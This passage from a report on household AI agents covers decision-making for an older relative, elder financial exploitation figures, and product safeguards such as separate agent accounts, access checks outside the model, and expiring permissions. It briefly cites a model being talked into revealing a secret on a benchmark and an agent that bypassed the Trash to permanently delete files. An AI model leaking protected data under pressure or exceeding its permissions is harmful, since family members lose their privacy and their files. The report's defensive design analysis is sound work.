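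An agent isn't qualified to assess capacity. If Tomas pays the same bill three times, it should ask him about it and perhaps suggest that he see a doctor, but it shouldn't start taking instructions from Ana instead of him. It can make decisions easier for him by asking one question at a time, in plain words, at an hour when he is usually alert.

### Deciding for Tomas or helping him decide

When Tomas can't make a decision, someone else may have to make it for him, which is called substituted decision-making. In England and Wales, the attorney must act in his best interests, which includes considering his past and present wishes. Under a uniform act that many US states have adopted, an attorney must follow Tomas's reasonable expectations as far as the attorney knows them, and otherwise act in his best interest.

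Supported decision-making leaves the choice with the older relative. A supporter finds and explains information, talks through the options and passes on the relative's decision. In 2015 Texas became the first US state to recognise written agreements of this kind for adults with disabilities. The UN committee on the rights of people with disabilities wants support to completely replace decisions made on a person's behalf. That is hard to apply to someone who is unconscious or can't express any preference, and most countries still allow someone else to decide.

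People can keep their independence while accepting a lot of help. *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (2025) describes the view that people remain autonomous by delegating tasks to someone who carries out their decisions. On this view, Tomas is still in charge if he chooses an electricity tariff and an agent fills in the form.

If the agent is supporting Tomas in making his own decisions, it takes instructions from him, even when Ana set it up and pays for it. It should read him the bill, tell him what happens if he doesn't pay, and check that it has understood his answer. It could steer him by leaving things out of a summary, since he can't easily tell what is missing. If Ana is lawfully deciding for him, the agent takes instructions from her, but only within her authority, and it should still look for evidence of what he wants.

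Old messages can provide such evidence, but they may be out of date. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), a study of AI agents in planning future medical care, notes that relatives struggle to judge whether a person's past wishes still apply. An agent could find a 2015 email in which Tomas said he would never sell the house, but the email wouldn't show whether he still thinks so.

### Theft by relatives, and the cost of shutting them out

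In the best-known US estimate, produced by the older people's organisation AARP with the research centre NORC, people over 60 lose $28.3 billion a year to financial exploitation. Of that, 72% goes to people they know, including friends and paid carers as well as relatives. According to AARP, the researchers combined three data sets and adjusted for duplicate and unreported cases. Earlier estimates ranged from $2.9 billion to $273.5 billion.

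The 72% depends heavily on the correction for unreported cases. AARP (2023) says that 87.5% of people exploited by someone they know never report it, compared with a third of those exploited by strangers. If the researchers simply scaled up reported losses at these rates, they multiplied losses to known people by 8 and losses to strangers by 1.5. Reported losses would then have been about $2.5 billion to known people and $5.3 billion to strangers, and the correction would have raised known people's share from about a third to nearly three quarters. The correction is reasonable, because victims often protect their families, but a modest error in the reporting rate would change the result a lot.

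Foong and colleagues cite a US study in which 5.2% of older people had experienced financial abuse by a relative within a year. Most relatives who help are therefore probably honest, although the figure doesn't show how often people steal when they have an older person's password.

Legal authority doesn't guarantee honesty either. Bolkan, Teaster and colleagues (2019), in *Preliminary Findings on Family Perpetrators as Designated Surrogate Decision Makers*, collected 450 confirmed cases of abuse by people with power of attorney, benefit payees and guardians in six US counties. They say no reliable data exist on how common such abuse is. An agent that checked only whether Ana had a valid power of attorney would miss this kind of abuse.

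Family circumstances are a poor warning sign of financial exploitation. *Elder Family Financial Exploitation* (Chan and Stum, 2020) covers 23 families, and most of the main perpetrators had moved in with the victim. But *Perpetrator Demographics Associated with Adult Protective Services—Confirmed Financial Exploitation Cases* (Enzler, Reyes-Ortiz and Burnett, 2019) analysed over 16,000 reported cases and found that investigators were more likely to confirm a report if the suspect lived apart from the alleged victim.

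Keeping relatives out can also harm the older person. Strangers take $8 billion of AARP's total, and 28% of the helpers in the Devon Fields survey spent time spotting or preventing scams. One man discovered that a neighbour he was helping had lost a lot of money to scammers and was paying for someone else's television licence. Unpaid bills can lead to late fees, a lapsed insurance policy or a house with no heating. A woman whose father had a stroke said in the survey that it was hard to manage his money while she waited for a power of attorney, and then for his bank to process it.

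An agent that worked only with people who had formal papers would turn away more than half of the helpers in that survey. It would do better to consider who benefits. An informal request from Tomas is enough for the agent to pay his gas company with his money, because the payment helps him and he can check it afterwards. An informal request is not enough for a payment to the person helping him.

### Bills, a suspected scammer, savings and alerts

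Suppose Tomas has signed a US power of attorney that lets Ana manage his bank accounts. It doesn't mention gifts or email. His memory has got worse, but nobody has found that he lacks capacity. Ana asks an agent to do four things:

| Request | Ana's authority | What Tomas wants | Ana's own interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay his bills | Clear | He has asked her to | Little |
| Block a suspected scammer | Covers his payments, not his friendships | He objects | She may inherit what he doesn't lose |
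| Move his savings to her account | None without an express power | Nobody has asked him | Direct |
| Hide bank alerts from him | Doubtful | Nobody has asked him | He wouldn't see what she does |

The agent should pay the bills. It can pay familiar companies their usual amounts without asking each time and send Tomas a short list of the payments every month. If a bill is twice the normal size or comes from a company he has never used, the agent should ask him before paying it.

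Tomas has been writing to a woman he met online, who now wants $3,000 for a hospital bill. Ana suspects a scam, and she is probably right to be worried. But if Tomas can understand and weigh the risk, he is entitled to keep talking to the woman, and Ana's authority over his finances doesn't let her decide whom he talks to. If an agent blocked anyone Ana called a scammer, a less honest relative in her position could use it to isolate him.

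The agent can still show Tomas how such scams usually work, point out that the woman has never agreed to a video call, and suggest that he talk to his bank before sending anything. UK banks can hold a payment they suspect is fraudulent for up to four business days, and some US states let banks delay payments by older customers. Tomas might also agree to a waiting period on payments to new people, which would protect his money without ending the friendship.

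If he insists on sending the $3,000, the agent shouldn't make the payment itself, because it would probably be helping a thief. It should tell him so, and not pretend the payment failed. If a professional finds he can't understand the risk, Ana can use her authority to stop the payment. Blocking the woman's calls might still require a guardian or, in England and Wales, an attorney for health and welfare.

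Ana may also want the agent to search Tomas's email for evidence. Since her power of attorney doesn't cover the content of messages, the agent should ask him first, even if she knows his password.

The agent should refuse to move Tomas's savings to Ana's account. Anyone holding his power of attorney has to act for his benefit, and in the US they can generally make gifts only if the document allows it. If Ana wants to protect the money from the scammer, the agent could move it to another account in his name that is harder to withdraw from. If he owes her for groceries, the agent can repay the amount on the receipts and list the payment in his monthly summary. Even a gift he wants to make could hurt him, because giving money away within five years of applying for Medicaid, the US public health programme for people with low incomes, can delay his cover for a nursing home. He should arrange any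 large gift himself, preferably with a lawyer who doesn't also act for Ana.

Hiding the alerts could spare Tomas distress. A helper in the Devon Fields survey described someone who became very stressed about missing money because they didn't understand their statements. But the alerts are also how Tomas would find out if someone was stealing from him. The agent can offer him fewer alerts about small purchases and a plain explanation of each large one. If Ana asks it to turn off notices about transfers, new payees or changed passwords, it shouldn't do so.

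Ana's request to hide the alerts is more suspicious because she asked to move the savings on the same day, but this doesn't prove that she is stealing. The agent should refuse both requests, keep a record that Tomas can open, and tell him if anyone tries again to move his money to themselves. If he depends on Ana for meals or care, it should first ask him privately how he wants to receive such warnings.

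Tomas can cancel the power of attorney while he has the capacity to do so. If he tells the agent that he no longer wants Ana involved, it should stop taking her instructions about his accounts, without asking him to prove that he is competent. A scammer might have told him to say this, so the agent should keep warning him about the $3,000. It should also help him put the cancellation in writing and tell the bank, which may otherwise keep accepting Ana's instructions.

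### If her brother also holds authority

Suppose Tomas has named Ana's brother Marco as an attorney too. The document may let each act alone or require them to act together. Under the uniform US act, either can act alone unless the document provides otherwise. In England and Wales, Tomas can require joint decisions on some matters, such as selling his house, and let either attorney handle the rest.

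If Ana and Marco have to act together, the agent needs Marco's agreement even for the bills, though one approval can cover all the regular ones. If either can act alone, Ana doesn't need his approval, but the agent shouldn't just follow the latest instruction when they disagree. If Ana tells it to sell their father's shares and Marco tells it not to, it should leave the shares alone and ask Tomas. If Tomas can't decide and Ana and Marco can't agree, a court may have to decide.

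Marco's approval wouldn't make it acceptable to move the savings to Ana's account, because the money isn't his either. Relatives sometimes exploit a parent together. In 15 of the 23 families Chan and Stum studied, more than one person took part. They chose families in which exploitation had occurred, so this doesn't mean that a second attorney makes theft more likely. An honest brother is a useful safeguard if Tomas agrees to let the agent send him the same monthly list. Under the uniform act, an attorney who knows that another is about to misuse the power must tell Tomas, or take reasonable steps to protect him if he is incapacitated.

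If Marco's authority covers only medical decisions, he can talk to the doctor about their father's memory, but he can't direct the agent to stop a payment. At least in Texas, he also can't use that authority to get their father's messages from an email provider, because the *Texas Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act* excludes people who hold a medical power of attorney from its definition of an agent. If Marco thinks the woman online is a scammer, he has to persuade Tomas, or tell Ana so that she can talk to the bank.

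## Which product designs reduce these problems?

Many of the rules suggested so far need an agent to judge well at the right moment, for example by leaving Ana's videos alone when Ben wants to free up space. A company can also build its product so that the agent can't make the worst mistakes. It can give the agent its own account, check its actions with ordinary software, limit its permissions, or make it wait or ask before making lasting changes.

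### An agent with its own account

The first version of Google's AI agent CC, announced in December 2025, connected to one person's Gmail, Calendar and Drive (Google, 2025). In *This Google AI experiment wants to become your family's unpaid intern*, Oberoi (2026) explains that the family version has its own Google account and that up to six adults choose what to share with it. They can forward a single email, share a folder, or have everything from one sender, such as a school, go to CC automatically. According to Engadget's *Google's revamped CC is an AI agent for families and groups*, Google also doesn't let CC search members' inboxes or add or remove members.

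This design would prevent most of the exposure in Ana's search for the insurance renewal. If she forwards the renewal notice to CC, CC never sees Ben's therapy letter. A separate account also lets the provider apply its normal sharing rules to the agent. On Google Drive, only a file's owner can delete it permanently, so if Ana shares a folder of videos from her own Drive, CC can't permanently delete them at Ben's request, whereas an agent using her login could.

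The main drawback is that somebody has to do the sharing. CC can't find a renewal notice that nobody has forwarded, and whoever already handles most of the family's paperwork will probably do the forwarding too. Membership is also limited to adults in the US, according to Lilly. So Tomas could join but Mia couldn't, even though her school's emails might give CC a lot of information about her.

Digital Trends reports that, according to Google, CC answers only group members and won't share information or act outside the group without permission. Oberoi adds that it doesn't submit forms or payments by itself. Engadget mentions only "a user's permission", so it is unclear whose permission CC needs. If any member can approve, Ben could approve a form that contains Ana's medical details. The limit on sharing outside the group also doesn't restrict what CC tells Ben, because he is a member.

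Ben could also pressure Ana to share more. He could stand beside her while she sets up a rule that forwards every email from her bank to an agent that also works for him. She can change the rule later, but he may notice when her bank's messages stop appearing in the family's daily summary. The summary is also a risk because, as Lilly describes it, it lays out who needs to be where each morning. That is useful in most families, but it would give a controlling husband his wife's timetable without his having to ask. Ana would still be better off than if she had given him an agent with her password, because CC can't go through the rest of her inbox.

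Families also need to know what happens to the agent's memory when someone leaves. Mynavi News' *Google「CC」を家族向けAIエージェントに刷新、予定やタスクを最大6人で共有* (2026), a Japanese report on the launch, says CC asks for details it lacks and adds the answers to the group's memory. CC stores personal details apart from household facts, but it is unclear whether a departing member can remove their own details or whether one member can delete what another added.

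The single-user version's deletion rule would work badly for a group. In its help page for that version, *CC*, Google Labs warned that deleting an email or file didn't remove it from CC's memory, and that users had to disconnect from the service to clear their data completely. If Ben left a family group under the same rule, Google would have to decide whether disconnecting him erased only the facts about him or everything he had shared, including the boiler's service dates. A better design would let each person delete facts about themselves at any time and keep neutral household facts for whoever stays. Even then, the daily summaries that mention Ben would remain in Ana's mailbox.

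### Checks outside the model

Even when a developer tells a model to keep a secret, someone may talk the model into revealing it, as happened on Muses-Bench. Fan, Nie and Dai (2026), in *Harness-MU*, therefore move decisions about access out of the model and into the software around it. Their system works in four steps:

1. Before the model runs, a program looks up each person's rank and what they may see. It uses a list written in advance, so a person can't gain access by claiming to have it.
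2. A second program decides how to treat each person's request, for instance by granting it or by refusing and offering an alternative.
3. The model answers each person in a separate session. Ana's session contains shared information and her own history but not Ben's messages, so he can't slip instructions into it.
4. A final program searches each reply for anything the recipient may not see. If it finds something, it replaces the reply with a fixed refusal.

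The final check is a simple calculation. For every person k and every protected item m, the software requires

leak(k, m) × (1 − allowed(k, m)) = 0.

Here leak is 1 if the reply to that person contains the item, and allowed is 1 if the person may see it. Each is otherwise 0. Suppose the name of Ben's therapist is on the list and only Ben may see it. A reply to Ana containing the name gives 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, so the software blocks it. The same reply to Ben gives 1 × (1 − 1) = 0, so the software sends it.

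Fan and colleagues tested the system with four models on two of the Muses-Bench tasks. They report that it kept the protected information private in every attack in the access task. The score for serving people who had permission rose by 0.28 to 0.39, so a strict check doesn't have to make an agent refuse everyone. Accuracy in following instructions rose by up to 48.9 percentage points.

These results depend on a list of secrets, a list of who may see each one, and a ranking of everyone involved. The benchmark provides these, but a family doesn't have them. The final check also looks for particular words, so it could miss "Ben sees someone on Thursdays about feeling low" unless somebody had listed that wording. If "therapy" were listed, the check might block a message about physical therapy for Tomas's knee.

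The ranking is more worrying in a home. The system treats the highest-ranked person's main goals as requirements that every action must meet, and checks outside the model enforce rules reliably whether or not they are fair. If a family ranked Ana highest and she asked the agent to suspend Ben's phone line, the software would push the agent to do it.

Some useful checks, such as the street-address check in Zhao and colleagues' simulated shop, don't need a ranking. Similarly, a family drive could block permanent deletion of a file until the file's owner approved, regardless of who is in charge of the household.

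### Memory that records where facts came from

An agent's memory needs similar checks. *Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh et al., 2025) proposes a system with a private memory for each user and a shared one for everyone. Each stored fact has a permanent record of which agents produced it, when, and from which sources.

The system also keeps two maps that can change over time. One shows which agents each person may use, and the other shows which sources each agent may use. When someone asks a question, the system retrieves a shared fact only if that person may currently use all the agents that produced it and the answering agent may currently use all the sources behind it. Suppose CC's successor learned Ben's appointment time from a calendar he shared. If Ben later stopped sharing the calendar, the agent could no longer retrieve the time, even though it was already stored.

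This would help after a separation, when old facts can be as revealing as new ones. It would also let an agent identify Ben, not Ana, as the source of "the old videos can be deleted." The researchers tested this on question-answering tasks, not with families. Sharing memory reduced repeated lookups, and the agents' answers improved when the researchers granted access and worsened when they withdrew it.

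The design works less well for a joint mailbox. Ana and Ben are both allowed to use it, so a fact about Ben's therapy would pass the check when Ana asked. A family version would need to record whom a fact is about as well as where it came from. An agent would often have to guess whom a fact is about, and it could wrongly file Mia's therapy under Ben's name because his insurance paid for it.

### Narrow and expiring permissions

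When Ben connects an agent to an account, the agent often gets more access than the task needs. Gmail lets outside software request permission to read mail without permission to send it, but this covers the whole mailbox. It can't be limited to messages from the home insurer, so CC's forwarding by sender is an improvement. For the family drive, the agent could get permission to list files and move them to the trash, but not to delete anything permanently. That limit has to cover every way of deleting files, since Davidov's agent bypassed the Trash by using a text command.

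Permissions can also expire. Ben's agent needs the drive for one evening, so its access could end at midnight. Expiry would stop forgotten tokens from working long after a separation. But if permission to pay Tomas's gas bill expired while Ana was away, the bill could go unpaid. Access to read or delete things should therefore expire quickly, while access for regular bills can last longer and end only after several reminders. Reminders about a joint mailbox should go to both Ana and Ben, since it holds mail for each of them.

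People soon tire of granting narrow permissions one at a time. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent often can't know what information it will need, and that asking at every step defeats the purpose of having an agent. The paper suggests predicting whether the user would grant each permission.

In one study, 205 people recruited online trained an imaginary future assistant by deciding which of their data it could share in situations involving health, money, entertainment and other topics. The researchers then built a predictor that combines a language model, which uses the user's own earlier decisions, with a second program, which uses the decisions of people with similar preferences. Together they predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. Where the predictor was most confident, it was right 94.4% of the time, but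 limiting it to those cases left other decisions unpredicted. With no earlier decisions from the user, accuracy was 66.9%, and a history of one to four requests improved it by 10.8%.

Overall accuracy hides how often such a system would share something its user wanted kept private. Wu and colleagues also report that 92.8% of the predictor's positive answers were right and that it found 85.2% of the true positives. If a positive answer means permission to share, these figures together imply the following for 1,000 decisions:

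| What the user wants | Predictor shares | Predictor withholds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 593 | 103 | 696 |
| Withhold | 46 | 258 | 304 |

The predictor would then share about 15% of what the user wanted to withhold. It also learns from some mistaken decisions, because participants often gave an assistant more or less access than was appropriate.

The study predicts what people decide about their own data. If Ana's agent finds Ben's therapy letter, predicting that Ana would share it doesn't help, because the decision isn't hers. The agent could try to predict Ben's choice instead. But if he has never used the agent, it has to guess from other people's preferences, and such guesses were wrong about a third of the time even among the study's participants. The agent can still leave the letter out without asking anyone if Ben would probably object, but it should ask him before sharing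 it even if he would probably agree.

A predictor could also learn from choices made under pressure. If Ben has made Ana approve location sharing 20 times, the system will treat location sharing as her preference and may stop asking her. Products should therefore never predict consent to location tracking or access to private messages.

### Approval by a second person

A product can require the agent to get approval from the person an action would affect. If Ben asks the agent to delete Ana's videos, for example, it would need Ana's approval first. A step-up check, which makes the user verify their identity again, wouldn't protect her, because Ben really is the one asking.

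Approval is likely to take longer when more people have to give it. Suppose each relative has an 80% chance of answering on the same day, independently of the others. If the agent needs answers from Ana, Mia and Tomas instead of just Ana, its chance of having them all that day falls from 80% to 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Frequent requests also encourage people to tap "approve" without reading, so the agent should ask only about things that matter.

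Requiring a second person's approval protects that person but also gives them power over the person making the request. A product that required both spouses to approve every security change would be easy to explain, but it would trap a spouse who was trying to leave.

### Delays and undo

Delays help when the affected person can't respond right away. Apple's Stolen Device Protection can require an iPhone's owner to pass a face or fingerprint check, wait an hour and pass it again before changing certain security settings, with no option to use the passcode instead. Apple designed the feature to stop thieves, so by default the delay applies only away from familiar places such as home. That default does little to stop a husband at home who knows the passcode, but the owner can set the delay to apply everywhere.

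A household agent would need delays longer than an hour. Suppose Tomas reads his messages every three days and the agent warns him before deleting his scanned letters. If the warning arrives at a random time and the delay is one day, he has about a one in three chance of seeing it before the deletion. A three-day delay would be long enough. Starting the delay only when he opens the message would protect him even better, but he could then block the deletion forever by never opening it, which seems acceptable for irreplaceable files.

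Undo is usually better than a delay because Ben gets what he wants straight away. Moving Ana's videos out of the main folder for 30 days does little harm if she hears about it on the first day. Undo is much less useful for email because Gmail lets people cancel a message for at most 30 seconds after sending it, which doesn't help Ana if she is on a plane.

Delays need exceptions for emergencies. They also shouldn't apply when Ana withdraws Ben's access to her own accounts, because a waiting period would let him keep that access for longer and might warn him. Undo needs a limit too. If Ana stops sharing her location, Ben's phone shouldn't offer him a button to turn sharing back on.

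### Activity logs each member can read

Logs are much more useful when the agent has its own account, because the family can tell its actions from everyone else's. A good entry would show what the agent did, when, who asked, and how to reverse it. CC's daily summary already does part of this by listing the tasks CC completed the day before. If Ana reads that the agent moved 300 gigabytes to the trash for Ben, she can restore her videos.

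A complete log that everyone could read would have the same dangers as notifying everyone about everything. Even a vague entry such as "private task, 23:40" could lead Ben to demand an explanation from Ana. Each person should therefore see only the actions that affected shared things or gave away their own information, with no sign that anything was left out. Only Ana would then see her searches about her own life.

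The product also has to protect the log from the people whose activity it records. If Ben can delete entries, he can hide what he asked for, and if he and Ana share a login to the agent, he can read her view of the log. Keeping each person's view behind a separate login prevents both, unless he knows her passcode or makes her show him her view.

### Legal rules on records and loyalty

Companies may not build any of this unless customers demand it or the law requires it. The AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), a US Senate bill from July 2026, would introduce the idea of a "custodial user agent" and includes record-keeping rules. An older bill, the ACCESS Act, used the similar term "custodial third-party agent" for a service that a person authorises to manage their accounts on large platforms. The AI AGENT Act will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

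Record-keeping would help most in a dispute. If Ben's agent cancelled the family's insurance, a reliable record could show that Ana wasn't involved. But a duty to keep records for "the user" may not help her if Ben is the user. A law written for households would let her see the entries that concern her accounts and information, but not the rest of Ben's conversations.

Other proposals deal with whose interests an agent serves. Loyal Agents, a joint project of Consumer Reports and Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab, aims to make agents serve the consumers who use them. It responds to conflicts of interest between customers and companies. If an AI company earned a commission from a phone carrier, for example, its agent might recommend that carrier to Ana even though another was cheaper. A duty of loyalty would forbid this, which would clearly benefit the whole family.

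When Ana and Ben are in conflict, an agent loyal only to "the user" can make things worse. If Ben is the user, it might search their joint mailbox for evidence against Ana and treat her privacy as an obstacle. Making the agent loyal to the account holder instead wouldn't solve this, because it would still favor one of them over the other.

The law already has rules for people who serve several others at once. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, two people can jointly appoint one agent. Someone who acts for both sides of a deal must tell each of them so, treat both fairly and generally disclose facts that would affect their decisions. Trust law has a closer model for a household. Under the Uniform Trust Code, which many US states have adopted, a trustee with several beneficiaries must act impartially and give due regard to each one's interests. The trustee doesn't have to treat everyone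 identically, since one may be entitled to income now and another to what is left later.

An impartial agent on Ana and Ben's joint account would follow Ana's instructions about her files and Ben's about his, and favour neither on things they share. It would have to depart from the rule on disclosure, though, by passing on only facts about the joint task. If they want opposite things from the agent, such as help in a dispute over the house, they need separate agents, as they would after separating.

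Each of these designs protects against some harms and leaves or worsens others:

| Design | Harms it reduces | Harms it leaves or worsens |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with its own account | Searches through whole inboxes; confusion about who did what | Pressure to share; a daily timetable for a controlling partner; unclear deletion when someone leaves |
| Access checks outside the model | Leaks when someone lies to the agent or pressures it | Reworded secrets; strict enforcement of an unfair ranking |
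| Memory that records its sources | Facts passing from one person's task to another's; old facts surviving a separation | Secrets in a source that both people may use |
| Narrow, expiring permissions | Unneeded access; forgotten tokens | Missed bills after a lapse; too many requests for permission |
| Predicted permissions | Interruptions; some oversharing of the user's own data | Wrong guesses about co-users; forced choices treated as preferences |
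| Approval by the affected person | Deletion or disclosure without the owner's agreement | Coerced approval; a veto over someone's escape if applied too widely |
| Delays and undo | Permanent loss of files; hasty mistakes | Exposure of private information; dangerous waits in an emergency |
| Activity logs for each member | Hidden actions; disputes about who gave an order | Surveillance if entries are too detailed or people share a login |
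| Legal duty to keep records | Lack of proof after a dispute | Co-users who have no right to see the records |
| Duty of loyalty to the user | Agents that favour the company | Conflicts within the family, unless the duty includes impartiality |
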